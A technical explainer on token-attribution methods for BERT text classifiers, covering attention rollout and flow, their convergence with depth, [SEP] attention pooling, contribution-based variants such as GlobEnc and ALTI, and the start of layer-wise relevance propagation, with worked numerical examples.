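# Attention rollout, layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM as token-attribution methods for BERT

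## How BERT classifies a text, and what a token score means

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network for text that researchers at Google introduced in 2018. They first trained it on books and Wikipedia, mainly to guess masked words. A user then trains it further, or "fine-tunes" it, on labelled examples of a task such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The resulting classifier returns a score for each class but doesn't explain the scores. Even the smaller of the two standard versions has 110 million parameters, too many for a person to find the explanation by reading them.

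Token attribution methods are meant to help explain a model's output. They give each input token, which is a word or a piece of a word, a score for its part in that output. Attention rollout multiplies attention matrices across layers, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends the output score back through the network, and Grad-CAM weights attention or internal features by gradients. Some of the resulting scores are specific to one class, while others are the same for every class. How BERT turns a text into a class score helps explain this difference.

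### From words to a class score

Take a very short review with something for both sides: "superb acting, dull plot".

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses a vocabulary of 30,000 WordPiece units. Common words stay whole, while a word like "flightless" becomes "flight" and "##less". The tokenizer also puts a special token, [CLS], at the front and a separator, [SEP], at the end. If the vocabulary contains all four words, the review becomes seven tokens: [CLS], superb, acting, the comma, dull, plot, [SEP].

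Each token starts as the sum of three learned vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for the segment it belongs to (which matters only when the input is a pair of texts). The position vector is needed because the rest of the network has no other information about word order. In the smaller model, BERT-base, each vector has $d = 768$ numbers. The summed vectors for the review's $n = 7$ tokens form the rows of a matrix $X^{(0)}$ with 768 columns.

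This matrix then passes through 12 layers of identical design, numbered here from layer 1, nearest the input, to layer $L = 12$, nearest the output. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) numbers its blocks from the output instead, so copying a formula from it requires reversing the indices.

Each layer has two parts, and the first is self-attention. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the Transformer, the design that BERT follows, around it. Three learned matrices turn the layer's input into queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, with one row per token in each. Then

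$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV.$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ contains the dot product of every query with every key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a query, keeps the products from growing so large that the softmax has almost no gradient. The softmax exponentiates each entry and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials in its row. For instance, raw scores of 2, 0 and −2 become weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so even a negative score gets a small positive weight.

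Each row of $A$ corresponds to an attending token and each column to a token being attended to, so $A_{ij}$ is the weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and every row sums to one. The [CLS] row of a layer gives the weight of each token's value vector in the attention output at the [CLS] position.

BERT-base does this in 12 parallel "heads" in every layer, each with its own query, key and value matrices of width 64. It then concatenates the heads' outputs and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. Across its 12 layers, one pass over the review produces 144 attention matrices, each seven by seven.

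The second part of the layer is a feed-forward network, which linearly maps each token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinearity called GELU, and linearly maps the result back to 768. It processes each token separately, using the same weights for every token, so attention is the only step that moves information between positions.

Around each part runs a residual connection, which adds the part's input to its output, followed by LayerNorm:

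$$Z^{(l)} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(X^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{MultiHead}(X^{(l-1)})\big),$$
$$X^{(l)} = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(Z^{(l)} + \mathrm{FFN}(Z^{(l)})\big).$$

LayerNorm takes one token's vector $x$, subtracts the mean $\mu$ of its entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta,$$

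with $\epsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because of the residual connection, a token's own vector carries straight on to the next layer even if its attention weight on itself is zero. An attribution that uses only $A$ leaves that route out.

After layer 12 the classifier discards everything except the [CLS] vector, $c$. Devlin and colleagues describe a single classification matrix acting on it. The software that many of the later experiments use has one more step, which the documentation page Hugging Face's *BERT* calls the pooler: a linear layer and a tanh, with weights from BERT's pretraining. A last linear layer then gives one number per class:

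$$p = \tanh(W_p c + b_p), \qquad z = Wp + b.$$

The entries of $z$ are the logits. Suppose the review gets 1.2 for positive and 0.4 for negative. A softmax turns these into probabilities of 69% and 31%, so the classifier predicts "positive". The word "dull" could affect this prediction only through attention steps that carried information from its position to [CLS], perhaps through several other positions first.

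A token's score can depend on whether it explains a logit or a probability. Adding the same amount to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, so if a token raises both equally, it changes the positive logit but not the positive probability.

### Signed scores, unsigned scores and the target class

We write $r_j$ for the score of token $j$. We need to know what kind of number these scores are before we can ask whether they are good.

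A signed score can be positive or negative. If the method explains the positive class, "superb" should score above zero and "dull" below. An unsigned score gives only a magnitude, so both words can score high, and the scores don't distinguish praise from complaint. Attention weights are unsigned because the softmax outputs only positive numbers. Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, regard this as a drawback because polarity makes it easier to connect a word with a decision. They also try a version that skips the softmax and keeps the negative raw scores. Chefer and colleagues also worry that when a method cannot distinguish positive from negative contributions, two that should cancel can instead add up to a high score.

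The target class is the class whose score a method explains. It can differ from the predicted class, so one can ask which tokens in a review support "negative" even when the model predicted "positive". Methods fall into three groups by how they handle such a request.

A class-specific method returns a different map for each target class. For a review containing both "superb" and "dull", for example, it scores "superb" highest when the target is "positive" and "dull" highest when the target is "negative". A method is class-agnostic by construction if its formula contains no target class, so that it returns only one map per text. Reading off the [CLS] row of an attention matrix is class-agnostic in this sense, because BERT computes the matrix before the classification layer and changing the target class cannot alter it. A method is class-agnostic in practice if it takes a target class but returns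 nearly the same map for every one, for example by giving "superb" and "dull" high scores in the same proportions for both classes. The formula is enough to identify a method that is class-agnostic by construction, but detecting class-agnostic behaviour in practice requires running the method on the same text with two target classes and comparing the maps.

Whether a token score has a sign and whether it is class-specific are separate questions. The raw attention scores of Mylonas and colleagues have signs but no target class, so a negative score does not mean that a token counts against the positive class. If the two logits of a sentiment classifier always moved by equal and opposite amounts, a gradient-based score would flip its sign when the target class changed. Taking absolute values, as some implementations do to get a tidy heatmap, would then make the maps for the two classes identical,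 and the scores would no longer be class-specific.

A text can have several correct labels at once. Mylonas and colleagues select a separate explanation for each predicted label because different words may lead to each prediction.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and how to test for them

An attribution can be judged by its faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model's output depends on, or by its plausibility, which is how well it matches what people mark as the reasons. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) show how much the two can differ with an invented system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to distrust the cases with highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights by design have nothing to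 do with how the classifier decides.

Researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing token scores with human markings. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven datasets, including one of film reviews, in which annotators marked the snippets that support the label. Token-F1 combines precision, the share of the highest-scoring tokens that annotators marked, and recall, the share of marked tokens that are among the highest-scoring. Annotators do not fully agree with each other, and on the film reviews their Cohen's kappa was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (Lu and Ma, 2024) replaced the annotators with rankings by GPT-4, after checking a sample against one researcher's rankings. This is cheaper, but it measures agreement with another language model.

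Agreement with human judgement does not show that an attribution is faithful to the model. If BERT calls a review positive because it contains a director's name, a faithful attribution highlights the name and scores lower against human judgement for doing so. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that faithfulness tests should not use human judgement or correct labels. The remaining option is to change the input and observe how the output changes.

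The simplest version is the leave-one-out score. Remove or mask token $j$, run the model again, and take the difference:

$$\Delta_j = z_t(x) - z_t(x_{\setminus j}),$$

where $z_t$ is the logit of target class $t$ and $x_{\setminus j}$ is the text without token $j$. Researchers vary the recipe, and the variations matter. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, swap each token for an "unknown" token and record the effect on the probability of the correct class. Others add up the absolute changes in all class probabilities, which gives an unsigned score with no target class in it.

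Leave-one-out is known to underrate redundant tokens. In "superb, wonderful acting", removing either adjective may barely change the model's output because the other remains. Both adjectives then score near zero, even though together they determine the prediction.

Perturbation tests remove many tokens in the order the attribution ranks them. If the most relevant tokens are removed first, a good ranking makes the target score fall steeply. If the least relevant are removed first, the score should stay high for as long as possible. A third test, activation, starts from an empty text and adds tokens back, most relevant first, so a good ranking makes the score rise early. Experimenters usually summarise each run as the area under the score curve, and whether a large or small area is better depends on the test.

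"Least relevant first" is also ambiguous when scores have signs. It could mean removing the comma first, because its score is nearest zero, or removing "dull" first, because its score for the positive class is the most negative. Removing "dull" should raise the positive score. Only a signed method can exploit this, so comparing it with an unsigned method partly measures the effect of having signs.

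DeYoung and colleagues use two measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the top-ranked tokens are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when *only* those tokens are kept. A good attribution has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. As an invented example, if the positive probability of the review is 0.69, falls to 0.30 without "superb", and rises to 0.95 for "superb" alone, then comprehensiveness is 0.39 and sufficiency is −0.26. Sufficiency is negative because the probability is higher for the word alone than for the whole review. They average each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens so that the result doesn't depend on one cut-off.

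All these tests share the weakness that the classifier did not learn from reviews with tokens removed or replaced. Even BERT's own mask token never appears during fine-tuning, as Devlin and colleagues note. Part of any drop may therefore come from the unfamiliar input. It is hard to say how much, but Lu and Ma found that, on BERT, deleting tokens gave similar results to replacing them with padding, which is mildly reassuring.

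Jacovi and Goldberg add that an attribution reduces a complicated computation to one number per token, so there will always be some input on which the two don't match. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, rather than whether it is faithful at all.

### Why attention weights looked like explanations

Attention weights seem to be ready-made token attributions, because the model already computes them, they add up to one, and their name suggests that they show which tokens influenced the output. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" and pointed to heads whose behaviour appeared to follow sentence structure. Attention heatmaps soon became common as explanations in papers.

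In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They worked mainly with a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that runs over the text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that the weights, if they explain the prediction, should agree with other measures of importance, and that very different weights should produce a different prediction.

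Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights could produce the same output. On IMDB film reviews, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 is identical order and 0 is no relation) was about 0.37 between attention and gradients, and about 0.3 between attention and leave-one-out scores. In one negative review, attention was concentrated on the word "waste". When Jain and Wallace replaced these weights with ones concentrated on "was" and left the rest of the model unchanged, the output was still 0.01.

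Wiegreffe and Pinter replied within the year. According to Jacovi and Goldberg, they objected to altering the weights one text at a time, and trained models to mimic the original's predictions with different attention. Such models can also serve as counter-examples, but Wiegreffe and Pinter used the approach to argue as well that some attention weights carry useful information about the model. Jain and Wallace's first test is also open to doubt because, as they admit, gradients and leave-one-out scores are imperfect standards of comparison.

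When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that handles each word on its own, the correlation between attention and gradients on IMDB rose from 0.37 to about 0.65, and it rose on every other dataset too. So attention tracks importance much better when the vector at position $j$ contains only word $j$. DeYoung and colleagues also suspect that attention tracks importance poorly because the encoder mixes its inputs. This bears directly on BERT, whose encoder also mixes information across words.

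BERT mixes the token vectors in every layer. By layer 12, the vector at the position of "dull" holds information from all seven tokens, so a high attention weight on that position is weak evidence about the word "dull" itself. Abnar and Zuidema therefore argue that scoring words requires tracing the weights back through all the layers to the input. Chefer and colleagues also object that the weights are computed only from queries and keys, a problem that tracing doesn't solve. A token with a large weight adds almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero.

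## Attention rollout: multiplying attention across layers

Attention rollout traces BERT's attention weights layer by layer from the final [CLS] vector back to the input tokens. It needs one forward pass and no gradients. Because it doesn't use the classifier's output, it gives each token the same score whichever class is being explained.

### The algorithm

First average the heads' attention matrices within each layer, 12 of them in BERT-base, into a single matrix $\bar A^{(l)}$. Then mix in the identity matrix $I$ to stand for the residual connection, multiply the layers together with the top layer on the left, and read off the row that belongs to [CLS]:

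$$\hat A^{(l)} = 0.5\,\bar A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}, \qquad r_j = R_{[\mathrm{CLS}],\,j}.$$

Abnar and Zuidema justify the identity matrix by writing an attention step with its residual connection as $V_{l+1} = V_l + AV_l = (I + A)V_l$. Each row of $I + A$ sums to two, so they halve the matrix to make each row sum to one.

Take a two-layer encoder with one head and three tokens: [CLS], "not" and "good". In layer 1 the three attention rows are (.2, .3, .5), (.1, .6, .3) and (.1, .5, .4). In layer 2 only the [CLS] row matters, and it is (.4, .4, .2). Mixing in the identity gives

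$$\hat A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} .6 & .15 & .25\\ .05 & .8 & .15\\ .05 & .25 & .7\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat A^{(2)}_{[\mathrm{CLS}]} = (.7,\ .2,\ .1),$$

and the rollout scores are a weighted sum of the rows of $\hat A^{(1)}$:

$$.7\,(.6, .15, .25) + .2\,(.05, .8, .15) + .1\,(.05, .25, .7) = (.435,\ .29,\ .275).$$

Layer 2 alone gives "not" twice the weight of "good". Rollout makes their weights almost equal because the [CLS] position attended more to "good" than to "not" in layer 1, and most of the weight in the layer 2 row is on the [CLS] position.

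Leaving out the identity matrix gives (.14, .46, .40). The share of [CLS] falls by two thirds because the calculation no longer accounts for the vector that the residual connection carries up unchanged.

Some code adds the identity without halving the sum, which changes only the scale. Since $I + \bar A^{(l)} = 2\hat A^{(l)}$, the product over $L$ layers is exactly $2^L R$. In the example, the [CLS] row becomes (1.74, 1.16, 1.10), four times the scores above. In a 12-layer BERT, the factor is 4,096. Dividing the row by its sum recovers the same map. Changing the *ratio* of identity to attention, say to 0.9 and 0.1, would give a different map.

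Each entry of the product is also a sum over paths. Each token position in each layer can be drawn as a point, with lines to the points one layer below weighted by the entries of $\hat A$. Three paths lead from the top [CLS] to the input "good". The path through the [CLS] position in the middle has weight .7 × .25 = .175, the one through "not" has .2 × .15 = .03, and the one through "good" has .1 × .7 = .07. They add up to .275. For a seven-token review in BERT-base, there are $7^{11}$ such paths to each input token, almost two billion, and matrix multiplication adds up their weights without listing them.

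### What the formula leaves out

If each layer only added the attention-weighted average of all the token vectors to each token's vector, the final [CLS] vector would be an exact weighted sum of the input vectors, and rollout would give the weights. BERT's layers also perform other operations, so rollout is an approximation that gets worse the more those operations affect the result.

Rollout's biggest omission is probably the value vectors. It keeps the weight $A_{ij}$ but drops the vector that the weight multiplies, so a token with a value vector close to zero can still score high. Averaging the heads has a similar flaw, because a head counts as much as any other even if the output projection reduces its output almost to zero.

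Rollout also leaves out LayerNorm and the feed-forward networks. In each BERT-base layer, the feed-forward network has about twice as many weights as the attention part. It can amplify or erase information at a position, whereas rollout assumes that all information reaching a position passes on unchanged.

Rollout scores don't show whether a token raises or lowers a logit, because all the entries of $\hat A$, and therefore all the scores, are zero or positive. In "not good", the word "good" might push the positive logit up while "not" pushes it down, but rollout would still give them .275 and .29. The formula also leaves out the pooler and the final linear layer, which turn the [CLS] vector into logits, so a direction in that vector that the classifier ignores still counts in full.

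Rollout also assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally at every layer. When it multiplies the layers' matrices together, it therefore treats information as travelling through attention in six of BERT's 12 layers on average, whatever the text. Later measurements put attention's share much lower.

Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) point out in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* that rollout uses the attention matrices that route information in the model, but averages them across heads and multiplies them across layers, which the model never does.

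### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which uses the same graph but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A token's score is the maximum flow between the top [CLS] and that token within these capacities. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so its weight is the minimum of the weights along it, whereas rollout uses their product.

In the worked example, the routes share no edges, so each token's flow is the sum of the smallest weight on each of its routes. The flow is .25 + .15 + .1 = .50 for "good", .15 + .2 + .1 = .45 for "not", and .70 for [CLS]. These scores don't sum to one because each is a separate maximum. Flow ranks "good" above "not", while rollout reverses that order using the same attention weights. With more layers, the routes overlap, and adding their minimums would exceed the capacity of the shared edges, so the method needs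 a maximum-flow algorithm.

That algorithm makes flow much slower to compute than rollout. For $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give running times on the order of $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow. With 12 layers and 512 tokens, the longest input BERT accepts, this is about three million steps for rollout and ten trillion for flow, ignoring constant factors. In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) call flow "unfeasible to compute". That is too strong for short sentences, but the amount of computation flow requires helps explain why later work mostly builds on rollout.

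### The original tests

The best-known results for rollout come from a small encoder that Abnar and Zuidema trained themselves, not from BERT. It had six layers, eight heads and vectors of 128 numbers, and was built from GPT-2 blocks without the usual masking of later tokens. It was trained only to read a sentence up to the verb and predict whether the verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular because it agrees with "key", not "cabinets". The model was right 96% of the time.

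They then compared each method's [CLS] scores with blank-out, their version of the leave-one-out score, on 2,000 test sentences. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which can be read like Kendall's tau. At the final layer, the correlation with blank-out was .29 for raw attention, .71 for rollout and .70 for flow. The correlations with input gradients were .46, .54 and .61, a much smaller gain over raw attention.

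Comparing rollout with only the final layer's raw attention makes rollout look a little better than it is. Raw attention in the first layer had a correlation of .69 with blank-out, about as good as the full rollout, which makes sense because the positions in layer 1 still hold their own words. Rollout after layer 1 scored only .32, although it differs from raw attention there only by the added identity matrix. In the [CLS] row, adding the identity changes no ranks except that of [CLS] itself, so the correlation on these short inputs depends heavily on where [CLS] ranks.

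Abnar and Zuidema also tried DistilBERT, a six-layer compressed version of BERT. The model was fine-tuned on SST-2, a dataset of short film-review passages labelled positive or negative. On 100 examples, the final-layer correlation with input gradients was .09 for raw attention, .13 for rollout and .14 for flow, with a standard deviation across examples of about .2 for each method. They describe all three correlations as very low, and with 100 examples the differences between them could easily be noise.

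Their test on BERT consists of two sentences with a masked pronoun, "The author talked to Sara about [mask] book" and "Mary convinced John of [mask] love". Flow matched the pronoun to which BERT gave the higher probability in both sentences, but rollout matched it only in the first. They warn readers to be cautious with the scores because of the simplifying assumptions behind them, and the evidence on BERT-type models supports that caution.

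### Why the rows converge with depth

In attention rollout, each row of $\hat A^{(2)}\hat A^{(1)}$ is a weighted average of the rows of $\hat A^{(1)}$, and each further layer averages the resulting rows again. This repeated averaging makes the rows more similar, so after enough layers the [CLS] row may look much like the row of any other token.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, work this out with a tool from the theory of Markov chains, the Dobrushin coefficient. For a matrix $P$ whose rows sum to one, it is half the largest total difference between any two rows:

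$$\kappa(P) = \tfrac12 \max_{i,k} \sum_j |P_{ij} - P_{kj}|.$$

It is 0 when all rows are the same and 1 when some two rows put their weight on entirely different tokens. The coefficient of a product is never larger than the product of the coefficients. Together with a bound for a single layer, this gives

$$\kappa(\hat A^{(l)}) \le \tfrac12\big(1 + \kappa(\bar A^{(l)})\big), \qquad \kappa(R) \le \prod_{l=1}^{L} \tfrac12\big(1 + \kappa(\bar A^{(l)})\big).$$

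In the worked example, the attention rows for [CLS] and "not" differ the most in layer 1, giving $\kappa(\bar A^{(1)}) = .3$. Mixing in the identity raises this to .65. The residual term therefore slows convergence, and when there are many tokens, it prevents a single layer from shrinking the differences by much more than half.

How quickly the bound falls depends on the attention. If every layer had a coefficient of .5, the bound for 12 layers would be about .03. If every coefficient were .9, it would be .54, which guarantees very little. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so each layer's coefficient is below 1. But Biccari and colleagues point out that the product still may not approach zero, since the coefficients could approach 1 as layers are added.

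To measure this, they trained Transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict people's ages from 72 blood and metabolic measurements, one token per measurement, and averaged the rollout matrices over the test set. The coefficient fell from .17 with three layers to .00076 with 11 and about .0000015 with 20, but the models' accuracy hardly changed, with $R^2$ staying between .68 and .70. The differences between rollout rows therefore didn't show how the deeper models used their inputs.

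Tokens can still get different scores when the rows become equal to each other, because the profile the rows share can be arbitrarily uneven. For example, a matrix in which every row puts all its weight on the first token has a coefficient of zero. Biccari and colleagues found that the common profile was clearly further from uniform in trained models than in untrained ones, with a total difference of about .15 against .02. In the limit, the scores no longer depend on which token is attending, and the [CLS] row is just the average row of $R$, which measures how much attention each token attracts from all tokens.

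The single-layer bound is usually exact. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, proves that it is exact when, for some pair of tokens with the most dissimilar attention rows, each attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. Adding the identity then increases the difference between the two rows. When the condition fails, adding the identity can eliminate that difference. For example, if two tokens attend only to each other, their rows don't overlap, but after mixing in the identity both rows are (.5, .5).

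Rola tested the condition on 512 passages of 128 tokens in two relatives of BERT, counting each passage at each layer as one case. Among ordinary words, the condition held in 99.7% of cases for RoBERTa and in all cases for DistilBERT. With the special tokens included, it held in 90% and 97%, respectively. But the bound for the whole product is loose. In three sizes of the image model DINOv2, it was five to thirty times larger than the measured coefficient, so rollout rows can converge considerably faster than the bound guarantees.

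DINOv2 is evidence that rollout can show tokens blurring together when the network keeps them distinct. The largest of the three sizes that Rola tested has 24 layers, and its averaged rollout has a coefficient of .0022. If rollout described the network accurately, every image patch would have nearly the same vector. Yet the patch vectors are good enough to label individual pixels and estimate depth, which interchangeable vectors would not allow. Rola concludes that rollout predicts a collapse "that does not happen" and that the parts of the network it omits must keep the tokens apart. These measurements come from tabular and image models, so they establish the mechanism but not how similar the rows are in a fine-tuned BERT.

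### Attention that pools on [SEP]

If rollout tends to measure which tokens attract attention in general, its scores for BERT may often favour the separator token, which often attracts the most attention.

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran the pretrained BERT-base on 1,000 Wikipedia segments, most of them 128 tokens long with two [SEP] tokens in each. The two separators received more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. Heads in early layers favoured [CLS], and heads in the last layers favoured full stops and commas.

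Clark and colleagues think that [SEP] works as a "no-op", a token that a head attends to when the head's function doesn't apply. In one head of layer 8, for instance, direct objects attend to their verbs, and words that aren't nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Gradients support this reading, since changing the attention to [SEP] has very little effect on BERT's output from layer 5 on. If [SEP] instead gathered a summary of the segment for other tokens to use, the [SEP] positions should attend broadly, but more than 90% of their attention goes to themselves and each other.

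The problem remains after fine-tuning. According to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, [SEP] and [CLS] still get a lot of attention, though how much depends on the task.

This is close to a worst case for rollout. Suppose every position behaves like the averages above, and paths are traced down from the final [CLS]. In each of layers 10 to 6, a path outside [SEP] follows attention with probability .5 and then lands on [SEP] with probability .5, so a quarter of the weight outside [SEP] moves there. A path already on [SEP] stays with probability .95, of which .5 comes from the identity and .45 from attention. After those five layers, roughly 70% of the weight is on the separators. This is a rough estimate, and a [CLS] token may not attend like an average one, but it shows how a token that contributes almost nothing can dominate the map.

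The common remedy is to leave special tokens out. Dropping [SEP] from the finished map and rescaling the rest is harmless, but it cannot correct the words' ranking because it leaves that ranking unchanged. Removing [SEP] from each attention matrix *before* multiplying instead deletes every path that passes through a separator and spreads the weight over the remaining paths. Rola notes, of the same step in a different setting, that the result describes a different chain from the original.

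### Replacing weights with measured contributions

A more thorough fix is to change the matrices before multiplying them. Ideally, entry $(i, j)$ would measure how much token $j$ contributed to token $i$'s new vector.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, supplied the first piece. For a single head, they write the attention output at position $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)\,W_O,$$

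where $W_V$ and $b_V$ produce the value vector and $W_O$ is the head's part of the output matrix. The term that token $j$ contributes is the vector $A_{ij} f(x_j)$, so they use its length, $\|A_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, in place of $A_{ij}$.

On pretrained BERT-base, this largely removes the [SEP] problem. The attention weight on [SEP] and the length of its transformed vector have a rank correlation of −.69, so larger weights tend to go with shorter vectors. For ordinary tokens, the correlation is −.06. When both weight and vector length are counted, the separators contribute little, as the no-op reading predicts. Common words also have short vectors, while attention weights are almost unrelated to word frequency, so BERT seems to reduce the contribution of frequent, uninformative words through the vectors.

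A 2021 follow-up by the same group added the residual connection and the first LayerNorm. LayerNorm looks awkward because it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the whole sum. But once the forward pass has fixed that number, the step is linear apart from a constant, so it can act on each token's term separately:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big(\sum_j z_{i\leftarrow j}\Big) = \sum_j \frac{z_{i\leftarrow j} - m(z_{i\leftarrow j})}{s_i}\odot\gamma + \beta.$$

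Here $z_{i\leftarrow j}$ is token $j$'s term, $m$ is the mean of its entries and $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the full sum. The group used this decomposition to measure how much of a token's new vector comes from other tokens, and found that it was far less than half. BERT mostly preserves each token's vector, so rollout's fixed half-and-half split overstates the mixing.

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extends the decomposition through the layer's second residual connection and second LayerNorm, takes the length of each resulting vector, and multiplies the matrices of lengths across layers as in rollout. It adds no identity matrix, because the measured contributions already include the residual vector. It doesn't decompose the feed-forward layer, whose GELU is nonlinear, so the layer's output doesn't split into one term per token. The feed-forward layer therefore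 affects the scores only through the standard deviation in the second LayerNorm.

They fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks and added the components one by one. The table gives the average rank correlation between the final [CLS] row and a gradient-based score for the correct class. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and HateXplain is a dataset of hate speech.

| Matrices multiplied | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
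|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | −.11 | −.06 | .12 |
| Weights, half-and-half residual (original rollout) | −.24 | −.05 | .13 |
| Weights, measured residual share | .19 | .27 | .53 |
| Vector lengths only | .44 | .47 | .43 |
| Lengths, half-and-half residual | .48 | .55 | .48 |
| Lengths, actual residual vector | .73 | .75 | .66 |
| The same, with first LayerNorm | −.21 | −.06 | .08 |
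| The same, with both LayerNorms (GlobEnc) | .77 | .78 | .72 |

Original rollout does badly here, and on SST-2 its token ranking has a slight negative correlation with the gradient score's. Replacing attention weights with vector lengths helps a great deal, as does using the real residual vector. This is reassuring, because these changes address the two omissions that looked most damaging in theory, the value vectors and the residual share.

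In the second-to-last row, adding the first LayerNorm, a real component of the network, makes the result much worse, but adding the second restores it. Modarressi and colleagues found that a few dimensions have extreme scale weights in both LayerNorms, and that these weights tend to run in opposite directions, so each LayerNorm partly cancels the other. Including more of the layer therefore doesn't necessarily improve the result. Because GlobEnc leaves out the feed-forward layer, it remains unclear how it would perform with everything included.

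The .77 is GlobEnc's correlation with a gradient score, which is the length of each token's gradient multiplied by its input vector. A high correlation shows that GlobEnc ranks tokens much as the gradient score does, but it is evidence of faithfulness only to the extent that the gradient score is faithful.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, object to using lengths at all. A long vector can point away from the sum it belongs to, and a few outlier dimensions can dominate its length. Their method, ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions), asks how *close* each token's term comes to the output of the attention block. Write $T_{ij}$ for token $j$'s term after the first LayerNorm and $y_i$ for the block's output. Then

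$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ij}\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ik}\|_1\big)},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values. This makes outliers count for less than squaring would.

A made-up two-dimensional example shows the difference. Three tokens contribute (5, 0), (−2, 1) and (1, 1), which sum to an output of (4, 2), with an L1 norm of 6. Their L1 distances from the output are 3, 7 and 4. Subtracting these from 6 and setting negative results to zero gives 3, 0 and 2, or shares of .6, 0 and .4. Ranked by Euclidean length, the second token would come above the third, 2.2 to 1.4, even though it points mostly away from the output. ALTI gives it a share of zero rather than a negative one, so ALTI's scores are unsigned, like rollout's.

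ALTI then multiplies the matrices of $c_{ij}$ across layers and takes the [CLS] row. On BERT and SST-2, removing its top-ranked tokens lowered the predicted probability by .317 on average, against .174 for GlobEnc and .074 for the original rollout. This test measures how the output changes when tokens are removed, so it doesn't depend on gradients as the standard of comparison. Ferrando and colleagues also found that including the second LayerNorm made almost no difference to ALTI, so the cancellation that matters so much for GlobEnc may be a side effect of measuring contributions by vector length.

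*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) introduces another method, Value Zeroing, which measures a token's contributions by setting its value vector to zero in one layer and checking how far the other tokens' output vectors move. The rest of the layer runs as usual, so the measurement includes the feed-forward part, which GlobEnc and ALTI leave out.

As in attention rollout, each row of ALTI's matrices sums to one, so the rows can still converge as the matrices are multiplied across layers, although more slowly where each token's own contribution dominates. All these matrices describe only how BERT builds the final [CLS] vector. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that ALTI leaves out the classifier on top, so it can't explain the output classes separately.

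## Layer-wise relevance propagation: the basic rules

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the classifier's output, which rollout and related methods do not use. It divides the logit of one class among the neurons that feed that output, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below it, until the whole logit has been distributed over the input. Because LRP starts from the logit of a chosen class, its attributions can differ between classes.

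### Starting from one logit

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the method for image classifiers. They defined it through a requirement, conservation, which says that relevance must add up to the same total in every layer:

$$z_t = \cdots = \sum_j R_j^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \cdots = \sum_i R_i^{(0)}.$$

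$z_t$ is the logit of the target class, and $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ in layer $l$. A "layer" here is a single step of computation, so each of BERT's 12 Transformer blocks contains several layers.

For the review "superb acting, dull plot", the logits were 1.2 for positive and 0.4 for negative. To explain "positive", LRP assigns a relevance of 1.2 to the positive output and zero to the negative one. To explain "negative", it assigns 0.4 to the negative output and zero to the positive one. *What is relevant in a text document?*, an early application to text, repeats the backward pass for each class. LRP does not use the softmax, and *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* removes it before the backward pass.

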